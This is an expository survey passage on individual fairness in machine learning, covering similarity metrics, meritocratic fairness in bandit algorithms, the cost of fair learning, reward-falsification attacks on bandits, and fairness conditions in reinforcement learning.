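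Those judgements may be biased. Some methods for learning a metric use large panels of judges to cancel out mistakes, which works when the mistakes vary randomly from one judge to another but not when the judges share a prejudice. If two applicants of different races are really 0.1 apart and judges tend to put them 0.2 apart, asking 10,000 judges only gives a more precise estimate of 0.2. A bank could then treat the two applicants more differently than it should and still pass every test based on the metric. Psychologists dispute how much of this kind of bias is unconscious, but as Fleisher notes, conscious prejudice that judges hide would distort the metric just as badly.

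Fleisher recommends using group statistics as well, because they can reveal a bias that nobody notices in individual pairs. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, raise the same concern about medical risk scores. A young, obese patient and an old, fit one have very different records but may be equally likely to have a stroke, so a person has to decide what counts as similar, and that choice may introduce bias. Their measure tests how accurately a model ranks patients by risk within and between groups.

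### What people are like and what a test records

People with the same values may still choose different metrics because they disagree about the facts. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the construct space, which contains what people are really like in the respects that matter, from the observed space, which contains what a decision-maker can measure. An employer, for example, may care how well applicants know a job but see only their years of experience. Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space. Since nobody can observe that space, a decision-maker has to make an assumption about it.

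One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between two people's measurements differs only slightly from the true distance between them, perhaps by at most 0.01. A college that believes this can use test scores as its metric. If its procedure changes the measured distances by at most a further 0.02, two applicants who are really 0.05 apart will receive decisions at most 0.08 apart.

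The rival assumption is "we're all equal", the belief behind the earlier adjustment of SAT scores. If the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter, a gap between their scores must come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when a measurement distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They cite research that found the SAT's verbal questions worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

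To see how the assumptions conflict, take the earlier example, in which group A's scores are 100 points lower than group B's and each 100 points counts as a distance of 0.1. One college trusts the scores, while another believes the groups are equally able and adds 100 points to every score in group A. At both colleges, each additional 100 points raises the chance of admission by 0.1.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Chance at the college that trusts the scores | Chance at the college that adjusts them |
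|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | B | 1300 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sam | A | 1200 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tom | A | 1300 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Ruth is at distance 0 from Tom and 0.1 from Sam under the raw scores, and these distances swap under the adjusted scores. Each college satisfies the Lipschitz condition under its own metric and violates it under the other's.

To satisfy both metrics, a college would have to give Ruth the same chance as Tom and the same chance as Sam. Sam and Tom would then have equal chances despite the 100 points between them. If both groups have applicants at every score, the same reasoning applies across the whole scale, so an applicant with 1500 points gets the same chance as one with 900. The college can satisfy both metrics only by almost ignoring the test, for instance by rejecting everybody.

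Friedler and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Equalising the groups' results is unfair to individuals if the measurements are accurate, but preserving the measured distances passes bias on to the decisions if the measurements are structurally biased. Both colleges may also be wrong. If the real gap between the groups is 50 points and the test shows 100, the first college puts group A at a 50-point disadvantage and the second gives it a 50-point advantage.

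The data often can't show which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose 30 per cent of each group reoffend, but the police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20 and 10 per cent. They would show the same rates if the police caught two thirds of the reoffenders in both groups and the true rates were 30 and 15 per cent. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the arrest records.

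Even a perfectly accurate test wouldn't end the disagreement. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college might want to select applicants for their ability when they apply, or for their potential at birth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a view in which groups start with equal potential, but unfair treatment, called "life bias", has since made their abilities differ. A college that holds this view might adjust the test scores even though it accepts that they measure present ability correctly.

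Friedler and colleagues classify the work of Dwork and colleagues under "what you see is what you get", because nobody can know the true distances without assuming that observations reflect them. This seems too narrow. Dwork and colleagues allow people to adjust a metric or make one up, and they mention that some colleges add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. Their method works with any metric, correct or not, so it is compatible with both assumptions and gives no reason to prefer either.

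### Values without a common scale

Fleisher's remaining objection would apply even if people agreed on all the facts and on which values matter. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which makes her application slightly better. The committee still can't decide between her and Bridget, and this seems reasonable.

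Fleisher argues that no metric can represent the committee's judgement. Let Alice be an ideal applicant. The committee was undecided at first, so Bridget and Claire must be equally far from Alice. It is still undecided after Claire's retake, so they must still be equally far from Alice. But Claire has improved, so she must now be closer to Alice than before, which is impossible because Bridget's distance has not changed. Fleisher infers that at least some of the values involved, such as intellectual achievement and community, have no common scale.

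The contradiction arises because Fleisher treats being undecided as being at exactly equal distances from the ideal. The Lipschitz condition doesn't require this, since its distances only limit how differently the college may treat two people. The committee could put Bridget 0.30 from Alice, and Claire 0.31 from Alice before the retake and 0.30 after it, without implying that it ever preferred Bridget. But the numbers would be partly arbitrary. A committee that can't weigh charity work against science prizes has no good reason to put Bridget and Claire 0.05 apart instead of 0.15, and the choice affects how differently the college may treat them.

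Fleisher considers replacing the distances with a partial ranking of how similar people are. The ranking would have to treat Bridget, Claire and the improved Claire as tied, although Claire's application has clearly improved, and it wouldn't show how large any difference was. Group measures avoid the problem because they require only knowing who belongs to which group.

### A metric that people can contest

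Dwork and colleagues never claimed that their method could do without moral judgements. They cited the philosopher John Rawls as a precedent for keeping the metric public and open to revision. Publishing the metric makes the judgements behind it easier to challenge. Sam could point out that the first college's metric puts him 0.1 away from Ruth, and argue that the test understates his ability by 100 points. Critics could also check whether the distances between two groups were larger than the evidence justified. But publishing the metric doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the public shares. A public metric for political office in Aristotle's Athens would have put free men far from slaves, and the people with the power to revise it would probably have seen nothing wrong with that.

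To improve a metric, people also need some idea of what it should approximate. If everyone agrees that loan applicants should be compared by how likely they are to repay, a bank can check the metric against what borrowers later do, at least for those it lends to. Admissions are harder because students' later grades can show whether a test predicted them well, but not whether a college should make allowances for an applicant who went to a bad school. Anyone who wanted to revise the metric to change those allowances would have to defend the change with arguments that the Lipschitz condition doesn't provide.

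## What changes when merit must be learned from experience?

If everyone agrees to compare loan applicants only by how well they would repay, repayment supplies the measure of similarity and nobody has to publish a separate metric. But a bank doesn't know in advance who will repay. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) asked in *Fairness in Learning* what fairness requires of the bank while it is still finding out. They treated lending as a bandit problem and replaced the external metric of Dwork and colleagues with each applicant's expected reward.

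### A worse applicant is never favoured

Each arm in the model stands for a population, such as an ethnic group. In every round, one applicant arrives from each of k populations. The bank sees some information about each applicant, called the context, lends to one of them, and observes the reward from that loan only. The applicant from population j has context x_j and expected reward f_j(x_j). Each population has its own function f_j because the same record can predict different rewards in different populations. For instance, a college might give SAT scores less weight in a wealthy population that employs tutors.

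In a simpler version without contexts, each arm has a fixed but unknown average reward. This version fits a loan officer who has sorted applicants into k classes and can't tell the members of a class apart.

Let p_j be the probability with which the algorithm chooses applicant j. The algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of applicants i and j:

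p_i > p_j only if f_i(x_i) > f_j(x_j)

This condition is called meritocratic fairness. The bank may give i a better chance than j only if i really is the better prospect, so two equally good applicants must have equal chances. The allowance δ is necessary because a run of unrepresentative repayments can mislead any learner. It applies to the history as a whole, so with δ = 0.05 there must be at least a 95 per cent chance that every round is fair.

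The definition allows a population that is less creditworthy on average to receive fewer loans, so it doesn't require statistical parity. But on a day when that population's applicant is at least as good as another population's, the bank must not favour the other applicant.

Joseph and colleagues also considered a weaker rule, which only requires equal chances for applicants with equal expected rewards. They remark that this rule is a special case of the family of definitions that Dwork and colleagues proposed. Suppose the distance between two applicants is 0 if their expected rewards are equal and 1 otherwise. Under the statistical distance, the Lipschitz condition then requires equal probabilities for applicants with equal expected rewards and does not constrain other pairs.

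Unlike the Lipschitz condition, the full definition takes into account which applicant is better, so it rules out favouring the people least likely to repay. But it is more lenient about treating similar applicants differently. If two applicants have expected rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, the bank may choose the better one every time, whereas a Lipschitz condition that put them 0.01 apart would keep their chances of being chosen within one percentage point of each other.

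### Why a fair learner is slower

A bank that knew the expected reward from lending to each applicant could choose the best one and draw lots in case of a tie, which would maximise its profit and be perfectly fair. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, by contrast, fairness costs a vendor money when the vendor would rather treat similar people differently. The central finding of Joseph and colleagues is that fairness still costs the bank money while it is learning the expected rewards.

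Suppose a bank lends to three pools of applicants, A, B and C. After some months it has a confidence interval for each pool's average reward, a range that very probably contains the true average. The intervals are [0.6, 0.8] for A, [0.5, 0.65] for B and [0.2, 0.4] for C. The standard bandit algorithm UCB (upper confidence bound) chooses the pool whose interval has the highest upper end, which is A. If A's rewards are disappointing, its interval will move down, and the algorithm will switch once another pool's upper end is higher.

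This is an efficient way to learn, but the true averages could be 0.61 for A and 0.64 for B. UCB would then favour the worse pool. The bank would lose only 0.03 per round on average, but applicants in pool B would lose loans to slightly worse prospects. The data don't yet show whether A or B is better, or whether they are equal. Choosing A and B with equal probability is the only policy that is fair in all three cases, so a fair learner has to do this until it can tell them apart.

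### Chained confidence intervals

The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues designed, FairBandits, begins with the interval [0, 1] for every arm and repeats four steps:

1. Find the arm whose interval reaches highest.
2. Link every two arms whose intervals overlap, and collect all arms that a chain of links connects to the top arm.
3. Choose one of the collected arms, each with the same probability, and drop all other arms for good.
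4. Observe the reward and update the interval of the chosen arm.

In the example, the intervals of A and B overlap between 0.6 and 0.65, so each pool gets a probability of one half. C's interval ends at 0.4, below the start of B's at 0.5, so the algorithm drops C. This is fair because C must be worse than both A and B if all three intervals are correct.

Suppose C's interval were [0.2, 0.52]. It would overlap B's interval but not A's, so the bank could be confident that C was worse than A. But the bank would still have to give B the same chance as A, because B might be as good as A, and C the same chance as B, because C might be as good as B. All three pools would therefore get a probability of one third.

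For an arm that the algorithm has tried n times by round t, the interval is

observed average ± √( ln(π²(t + 1)² / 3δ) / 2n )

With three arms and δ = 0.05, each arm has been tried about 1,000 times after 3,000 rounds, and its interval is about 0.2 wide. The logarithm makes the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true average in every round. Fairness then follows because the arms in the chain have equal probabilities of being chosen, and every dropped arm is worse than all of them.

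### The k³ bound

With k arms, the regret of FairBandits over T rounds is at most on the order of √(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)), so the average regret per round becomes small only once T is well above k³. Without the fairness constraint, an algorithm needs on the order of k rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the constraint raises the number of rounds needed from 10 to 1,000 for 10 arms, and from 100 to a million for 100 arms.

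The cube comes from the chaining. If k intervals of width w form a chain, the best and worst arms can differ by up to k × w, so the bank can rule out large losses only when w is about 1/k. An interval that narrow takes about k² observations of each arm. Since the algorithm chooses among k arms at random, it needs about k × k² = k³ rounds to collect those observations.

No fair algorithm can avoid this loss in the worst case. To prove it, Joseph and colleagues constructed a series of arms whose possible average rewards are evenly spaced. With 10 arms, these averages are 1/30 apart and run from about 0.37 to 0.70. Each arm has one of two neighbouring values, with equal probability, so any two neighbouring arms are equally good with probability 1/4. A fair algorithm has to give neighbours equal chances until it has nearly ruled out a tie, which takes about k² observations of an arm. It soon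 becomes clear that the top arms are better than the bottom ones, but the algorithm can't favour them while each arm might still be equal to the next. Until then it must choose at random, which earns about 0.53 per round on average, while the best arm earns at least 0.67.

The lower bound also holds under the weaker rule about equally good applicants. The difficulty therefore comes from having to treat equals equally before knowing who they are, not from the ban on favouring worse applicants. Most real sets of applicants will be easier than this ladder, because any wide gap between averages breaks the chain early.

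Regret measures only the bank's losses, but fair learning also hurts the best applicant, who has a 1/k chance of a loan during the lottery phase. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026) study a different notion of fairness, which concerns how evenly expected rewards are spread over the rounds, so that early participants don't bear the losses from exploration.

### Knowing what one does not know

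When the learner sees contexts, such as applicants' records, how much reward it loses by being fair depends on how rewards are related to those records. Joseph and colleagues showed that this loss is governed by the KWIK bound, an older measure of difficulty from a model called "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time. For each, it must either make a prediction very close to the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it receives feedback. The KWIK bound is the largest number of times it may have to output "I don't know".

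A bank can turn KWIK learners into a fair lending algorithm by running one for each population. Whenever any learner outputs "I don't know", the bank chooses uniformly at random from all k applicants. Otherwise, it puts a narrow interval around each prediction and uses chaining as before.

The conversion also works in reverse. We can use a fair algorithm with low regret to predict an applicant's expected reward by making it choose between her and an artificial arm whose reward we set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If it favours her when the artificial arm is worth 0.4 and favours the artificial arm when it is worth 0.5, her expected reward must lie between those values, because a fair algorithm never favours a worse option. If it gives both equal chances at two or more settings, we answer "I don't know". This can't happen too often, because the algorithm incurs some regret in at least one of those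 settings. A fair algorithm with low regret must therefore learn the merit of all applicants accurately, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm only has to find a good one.

If the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, the number of rounds a fair algorithm needs grows only polynomially with d. Fair learning can be much harder for conjunctions, where a loan pays off only if the applicant meets every condition on an unknown list, such as "has graduated from college, has a clean driving history and has never defaulted". With d yes-or-no attributes, the regret of any fair algorithm can be of order 2^d, while an unfair algorithm can keep it to order k²d, where k is the number of populations. For two populations and 20 attributes, that is about a million compared with 80, ignoring constants.

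To see where 2^d comes from, suppose applicants arrive in order of how many attributes they have, starting with those who have none, and all of them default. When someone with a new combination of three attributes arrives, nobody with all three has come before, so those three may be exactly what repayment requires. The data are equally consistent with a fourth attribute also being required. The same uncertainty arises for nearly all of the 2^d possible combinations.

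The unfair algorithm starts by assuming that every attribute is necessary. When a borrower repays without one of them, it crosses that attribute off the list for the borrower's population. If an applicant from one population meets every condition still on that population's list, the algorithm lends to him and gives no chance of a loan to an equally good applicant from another population who lacks an attribute that isn't really necessary. This speeds up learning because the bank never has to find out how good the rejected applicant was.

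### Dropping the groups

Requiring exactly one applicant from each population and exactly one loan per round creates competition that most lenders don't face. A follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016; published 2018), drops both requirements. Up to k people arrive in a round, from any mixture of groups, and the rule applies to every pair of them.

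If the bank must make exactly m loans, it ranks the chains and accepts whole chains from the top until the next one no longer fits, then fills the remaining places by lottery from that chain. For example, if there are four loans and the top chain has three people and the next has five, everyone in the top chain gets a loan and each person in the next has a 20 per cent chance. If the bank can make as many loans as it likes, it needs no lottery. It lends to everyone in any chain where at least one person's interval extends above zero, and with high probability this includes every applicant with a positive expected reward.

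An analysis specific to linear rewards also tightened the bound. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with 5 populations, 4 features and a separate reward function for each population, the 2016 bound becomes meaningful after about a million rounds and the new one after about 10,000. If the same reward function fits every population, about 400 rounds are enough.

Joseph and colleagues call their condition "weakly" meritocratic because it forbids a bank from favouring a worse applicant over a better one but doesn't require it to favour the better one. Always choosing among applicants by lottery satisfies the condition, much as rejecting everybody satisfies the Lipschitz condition. They regard it as a minimum requirement of fairness. It also doesn't correct biased data, since it assumes that the features and rewards reflect an applicant's true quality.

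Tolerating a small share of unfair rounds could further reduce the performance lost to fairness. An ordinary algorithm such as UCB already treats people unfairly in a shrinking share of rounds, but many people in total can still lose out to someone with less merit. Joseph and colleagues also see no clear way to allow a small fraction of unfair rounds without allowing discrimination against an equally small population.

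The paper also considers infinitely many choices. If the choices fill a square and the reward is linear, the best choice is at a corner. The algorithm compares the two corners that look best and picks the better one if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Otherwise it chooses at random from the entire square. Its regret over T rounds is of order log(T)/Δ², where Δ is the difference in reward between the two best corners, and no fair algorithm can do better than order 1/Δ. Fair learning is impossible on a circle, because every point has neighbours whose rewards are too close to its own to tell apart, and chains of such neighbours connect all the points. A fair algorithm must therefore keep choosing at random forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

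### A chance for whoever might be best

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, criticised the 2016 definition for allowing an employer to hire from a slightly better group every time, and to choose at random even when one group is far better. They first proposed smooth fairness, which applies the Lipschitz idea to arms, so that the employer must choose groups with similar reward distributions with similar probabilities. A permanent lottery also satisfies this, so they added calibrated fairness, under which an arm's probability of being chosen must equal its probability of giving the highest reward.

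In one example, one arm always pays 1, while a riskier arm pays 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Their average payoffs are 1 and 0.8, so meritocratic fairness allows the employer to choose the safe arm every time. Calibrated fairness requires the employer to choose the risky arm 40 per cent of the time, because that is how often it pays more.

This gives strong individuals from a weaker group a chance, but the calibrated employer earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 per round instead of 1, however much it learns. The rule can also contradict meritocratic fairness. If the risky arm paid 1.1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, its average would be only 0.66, yet the employer would have to choose it 60 per cent of the time. The argument for calibration is weaker when the employer knows each candidate well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if the context removes all uncertainty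 about quality, the complaint about slightly better groups no longer applies.

No learner can be perfectly calibrated from the start, so Liu and colleagues measure fairness regret, the total amount by which the arms' selection probabilities fall short of their calibrated values. In the example, an employer who always chose the safe arm would add 0.4 to this total each round. Their algorithm first tries all arms equally. Then, in each round, it draws a plausible success rate for each arm from the data, simulates a reward at that rate, and chooses the arm with the highest simulated reward. When rewards are either 0 or 1, its fairness regret over T rounds with k arms is of order (kT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

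Others make the chance of selection proportional to merit, which is close to Aristotle's formula of equal ratios. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* defines merit as an increasing function of an arm's average reward. If two arms have merits of 0.6 and 0.3, the algorithm chooses them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Confusingly, *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) calls a similar proportional rule "meritocratic fairness". The proportional rule never favours the worse arm, but unlike the 2016 rule, it doesn't allow the algorithm to choose the best arm every time.

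Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, object to comparing rewards between groups. A university that hires researchers from different disciplines can't fairly compare their citation counts, and discrimination may have lowered the rewards of some groups. They rank each candidate within her own group and require the employer to choose the one with the highest relative rank, as in the relative similarity of Xu and Strohmer. If the candidates' rewards are independent between groups and vary continuously, the chosen candidate is equally likely to come from any group. When everyone in one group has a higher reward than everyone in another, a policy that always chooses the highest reward accumulates regret in proportion to the number of rounds when judged by relative rank, and the reverse is also true.

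A learner can also keep the original Lipschitz condition. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a bank's policy to satisfy the condition across all possible applicants, not just those who arrive in the same round. The bank then has to raise its approval probability gradually from 0 to 1 around the point where lending becomes profitable, so it earns less than an unconstrained bank even after it has learned everything.

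Learning is also slower, because the bank has to find the best shape for this gradual rise all along the boundary between profitable and unprofitable applicants. With d features, the regret after T rounds, compared with the best fair policy, is of order √T for d up to 3 and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) from d = 4. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the second rate when distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the second rate gives 10,000 for 4 features and about 215,000 for 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

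### Uniform fairness and tampering

The drawbacks of meritocratic fairness look much smaller in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). Its example is a video platform that chooses which creator to show to each viewer. The creators are the arms, and the viewer's profile is a context they all share. Uniform fairness requires that, with high probability, the platform never favours a worse creator in any round for any possible viewer, even a kind of viewer who rarely appears.

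For linear rewards, uniform fairness raises the minimax regret (the worst-case regret of the best possible algorithm) from order log T to order log² T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14, so fairness multiplies the regret by about 14, ignoring constant factors.

The extra logarithm comes from what Zhang and Wang call a confusion zone, the viewers for whom the estimates aren't yet precise enough to show which creator is better. To avoid unfair comparisons in any of the T rounds, their algorithm treats two creators as equal in round t if their estimated rewards differ by less than about √(log T / t). The chance that the next viewer falls into this zone is proportional to the zone's width, and so is the loss if she does. The expected loss in round t is therefore about (log T)/t. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T, so the total loss is about log² T. An algorithm without the fairness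 constraint can choose the creator with the higher estimated reward even in this zone, which removes one of the two log T factors.

This doesn't contradict the k³ bound. Zhang and Wang treat the number of arms as fixed and study how regret grows with time. They also assume that viewers come at random from a fixed population, that near-ties between creators are rare, and that each creator is clearly the best for some viewers. The ladder of arms violates the last assumption, because most of its arms are never the best choice. In simulations with 10 arms and 5,000 rounds, the fair algorithm made far fewer unfair decisions than standard algorithms did, and its regret was similar.

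A learner that infers merit from rewards can also be manipulated, since a creator's rivals can falsify clicks or ratings. Zhang and Wang show that a little falsification can be enough when rewards vary smoothly with the context. Suppose two creators are equally good for a whole range of viewers. An attacker falsifies some early rewards so that the algorithm underestimates one of them and stops showing her to those viewers. The total falsification needed grows only like a power of log T, but the number of unfair decisions grows in proportion to T. The order of the regret doesn't change, because the remaining creator is just as good for the platform, so a platform that monitored only its revenue might never notice.

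This hidden attack works only when creators are tied for a whole range of viewers. Two different linear functions are equal only along a boundary, so Zhang and Wang use another attack for linear rewards. It also needs little manipulation and causes lasting unfairness, but the regret grows in proportion to T, which a platform could notice.

They defend against this by exploring for longer and requiring larger differences before favouring anyone. If the total falsification is at most C, the regret for linear rewards is of order log² T + C, which is the best possible for a fair algorithm. In a simulation where the attacker targeted 5 of 10 arms, the ordinary fair algorithm deteriorated badly, while the robust version had much lower regret and made far fewer unfair decisions. But the platform must know C in advance, and Zhang and Wang leave open how to keep both guarantees without knowing it.

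## How was individual fairness extended to long-term discounted rewards?

In a bandit problem, a choice earns a reward for one round and does not affect the choices available later. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) dropped this assumption in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms that learn by acting, usually in a Markov decision process. Four of the five authors had written the first paper on fair bandits, and they kept its rule that a learner must never favour a worse option. They had to define "worse" for decisions that affect later ones.

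### Why one round's reward is the wrong measure

Their example is a firm that fills many positions over time. It can keep hiring from the parts of the applicant pool it knows well, which is reasonable if it wants a productive workforce now. It can also hire people whose backgrounds differ from those of its current staff, which may lower productivity at first but may eventually give it a richer and stronger pool of applicants. In the MDP, an action is a choice about whom to target and hire, and the reward is the immediate effect on productivity. The state includes the make-up of the workforce and the available applicants, both of which the firm's choices can change.

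Jabbari and colleagues rejected the simplest extension of the bandit rule, which would call an action worse if its expected immediate reward is lower. That rule would forbid any policy that gives up reward now to gain more later, as good policies in an MDP often do. They also thought that a decision's long-term effects should count in arguments about whether it is fair.

Suppose the firm hires one person per round. (Jabbari and colleagues attach rewards to states, but attaching them to actions makes the arithmetic shorter.) Hiring from the familiar pool earns 0.6 and doesn't affect later rewards. The first hire from a new pool earns only 0.2, because the firm doesn't yet know how to train such recruits. It learns how from that hire, so every later hire from the new pool earns 0.8.

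If the firm had to compare immediate rewards, it could never give the new pool a better chance at the first job, because 0.2 is less than 0.6. At most, it could draw lots. Applicants from the new pool would be at a disadvantage because the firm had never hired anyone like them, and a rule meant to protect applicants would stop the firm from correcting this by giving them priority.

Jabbari and colleagues therefore compare actions by Q*, the expected discounted total reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. At γ = 0.9, earning 0.8 in every round is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, so

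Q*(new) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4

Q*(familiar) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.4 = 7.26

The second line contains 7.4 because, after hiring from the familiar pool, the firm does best to hire from the new one in the next round. At γ = 0.5, the firm does best to always hire from the familiar pool, which is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2. Hiring from the new pool is then worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.0.

### Exact fairness

Let P(a) be the probability that the algorithm takes action a in state s, given everything it has observed so far. The condition of exact fairness is

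if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a) ≥ P(a′)

An algorithm is exactly fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this condition holds in every round, for every state and every pair of actions. If two actions have the same Q*, the condition applies in both directions, so the algorithm must choose them equally often. The algorithm must also meet the condition in every possible MDP, so having the right answer for one firm built in isn't enough.

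The condition covers the learning period because a firm turns away real applicants while it is still learning. Jabbari and colleagues warn that the firm could badly mistreat these people if unfairness were allowed during learning, especially if learning takes a long time or never ends.

In the hiring example, an exactly fair firm with γ = 0.9 must give the new pool at least half the chances of the first job. With γ = 0.5, it must give the familiar pool at least half. The order changes where the two totals are equal:

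0.2 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ) = 0.6 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 2/3, both pools are worth 1.8, and the firm has to toss a fair coin. At γ = 0, Q* is the immediate reward, so exact fairness becomes the one-step rule.

The discount factor γ therefore determines which applicants the firm may favour. Jabbari and colleagues take γ as given, and neither regulators nor applicants have a say in it, whereas critics can dispute a published similarity metric.

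The value of γ also depends on how often the firm hires, because it discounts rewards per round. Suppose two firms both value a reward a year from now at 80 per cent of the same reward today. One hires every year, so its γ is 0.8. The other hires every two years, so its γ is 0.8² = 0.64. With the example's payoffs per round, the first firm may favour the new pool and the second may favour the familiar one. An applicant has less reason to accept losing a job because of how often the firm hires than because she would contribute less than someone else.

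### The best policy is already fair

Jabbari and colleagues prove that, as in the bandit problem, a fully informed firm acts optimally and is exactly fair if it takes the best action in each state and breaks ties at random. Other optimal policies may be unfair. For example, at γ = 2/3, always hiring from the familiar pool is optimal, but it gives every job to one of two equally good pools.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, point out that under this condition, finding the best fair policy is trivial once a firm knows the rewards and transition probabilities, because it is an optimal policy. A fully informed firm therefore never has to give up profit to be fair in this sense. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, describe the earlier result as an incompatibility between meritocratic fairness and maximising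 utility, but the conflict arises only while the firm is still learning.

A firm that always chooses by lottery, ignoring everything it has learned, is still fair, and so is a firm that knows everything. The condition restricts a firm that acts on incomplete evidence, for instance by favouring the pool that has looked better so far.

### Two ways to relax the rule

Because exact fairness can make learning extremely slow, Jabbari and colleagues defined two weaker conditions, each with a tolerance α greater than 0. Approximate-choice fairness relaxes the comparison of probabilities:

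if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a) ≥ P(a′) − α

Approximate-action fairness relaxes the comparison of long-term rewards:

if Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, a′) + α, then P(a) ≥ P(a′)

With α = 0.2, the conditions allow the firm to give the new pool the following chances of the first job.

| γ | Q*, familiar pool | Q*, new pool | Exact fairness | Approximate-choice fairness | Approximate-action fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
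| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.6 | at most 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.6 | any |
| 2/3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | exactly 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | any |
| 0.9 | 7.26 | 7.4 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.4 | any |

Approximate-choice fairness stays close to the exact rule, since two equally good pools can get only slightly different chances. Approximate-action fairness is much weaker. If two pools have exactly the same Q*, the firm may always hire from one and never from the other. The condition no longer requires the firm to treat like cases alike and only forbids it to favour a clearly worse option.

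An optimal policy never chooses an action whose Q* is below the best, so it can't favour one that is worse by more than α. Every optimal policy is therefore approximate-action fair, including one that always breaks ties in favour of the same pool. The uniformly random policy is too, since it favours no action over another.

Jabbari and colleagues thought approximate-action fairness was the most fitting relaxation, partly because it allows efficient learning. They argued that it limits how serious a violation can be and forces a firm to learn about different populations until the firm is statistically confident which are substantially better. They saw this as progress because companies are often much less certain about the quality of applicants from underrepresented groups.

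The limit on serious violations applies to each decision separately, and small violations can add up. At γ = 0.9, the two pools differ by only 0.14, because Q*(familiar) includes the value of switching to the new pool in the next round. But if the firm hires from the familiar pool every round, it earns 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 in total instead of 7.4. This loss of 1.4 is ten times the difference that the condition measures, yet with α = 0.2 the firm complies in every round.

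Giving future rewards more weight doesn't help. For any γ above 2/3, the gap between the pools is 0.6γ − 0.4, which is always below 0.2. Jabbari and colleagues separately require their learning algorithm to perform close to optimally. A strict enough requirement would eventually move the firm to the new pool, but it protects the firm's productivity and helps the applicants only by coincidence.

A suitable tolerance also depends on γ. Jabbari and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so Q* is at most 1 / (1 − γ). An α of 0.2 is a tenth of this maximum at γ = 0.5 but only a fiftieth at γ = 0.9.

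### From people to actions

The definitions contain no metric on people, so nobody has to agree on one. However, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the bandit version seems to need strong assumptions about how people's features relate to outcomes. Because of this obstacle and the lack of an agreed metric, the paper leaves open whether individual fairness can be made practical.

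In the MDP version, the fairness condition compares actions instead of people. Jabbari and colleagues describe an action as a choice or policy that affects individuals, such as which applicants to target. If the actions are "hire from the familiar pool" and "hire from the new pool", the condition compares the pools but doesn't constrain how the firm chooses between two equally qualified members of the same pool. The firm could always prefer the one who went to the manager's old school.

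If each applicant were a separate action, the condition would compare individuals, but Q* would still include all the rewards that follow from hiring someone, many of which have little to do with her. In the example, the first recruit from the new pool earns the firm 0.2. The remaining 7.2 of her Q* comes from later rounds, in which the firm may hire other people. This works in her favour, but later rewards can also count against an applicant. If several employees would resign rather than work with a woman, hiring her could have a lower Q* than hiring an equally able man, and an exactly fair firm could refuse her every time because of their prejudice.

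*On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) accepts that merit depends on circumstances. It measures a person's merit by her expected marginal contribution, which is how much she would add to the decision-maker's utility given who else might be selected, rather than by a fixed score or ranking. For example, a third goalkeeper adds little to a football team, however good she is. This is a sensible way to choose a team, and it makes Q* easier to defend as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that the person who is more useful to the firm always has the better claim to the job.

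Jabbari and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition permits what they call "conditional discrimination". A firm never has to favour a better action, so it can hire from group A whenever A is better, toss a coin whenever B is better, and still be exactly fair in every round. If each group is better half the time, A gets 75 per cent of the jobs and B gets 25 per cent, even though the two groups are equally good overall.

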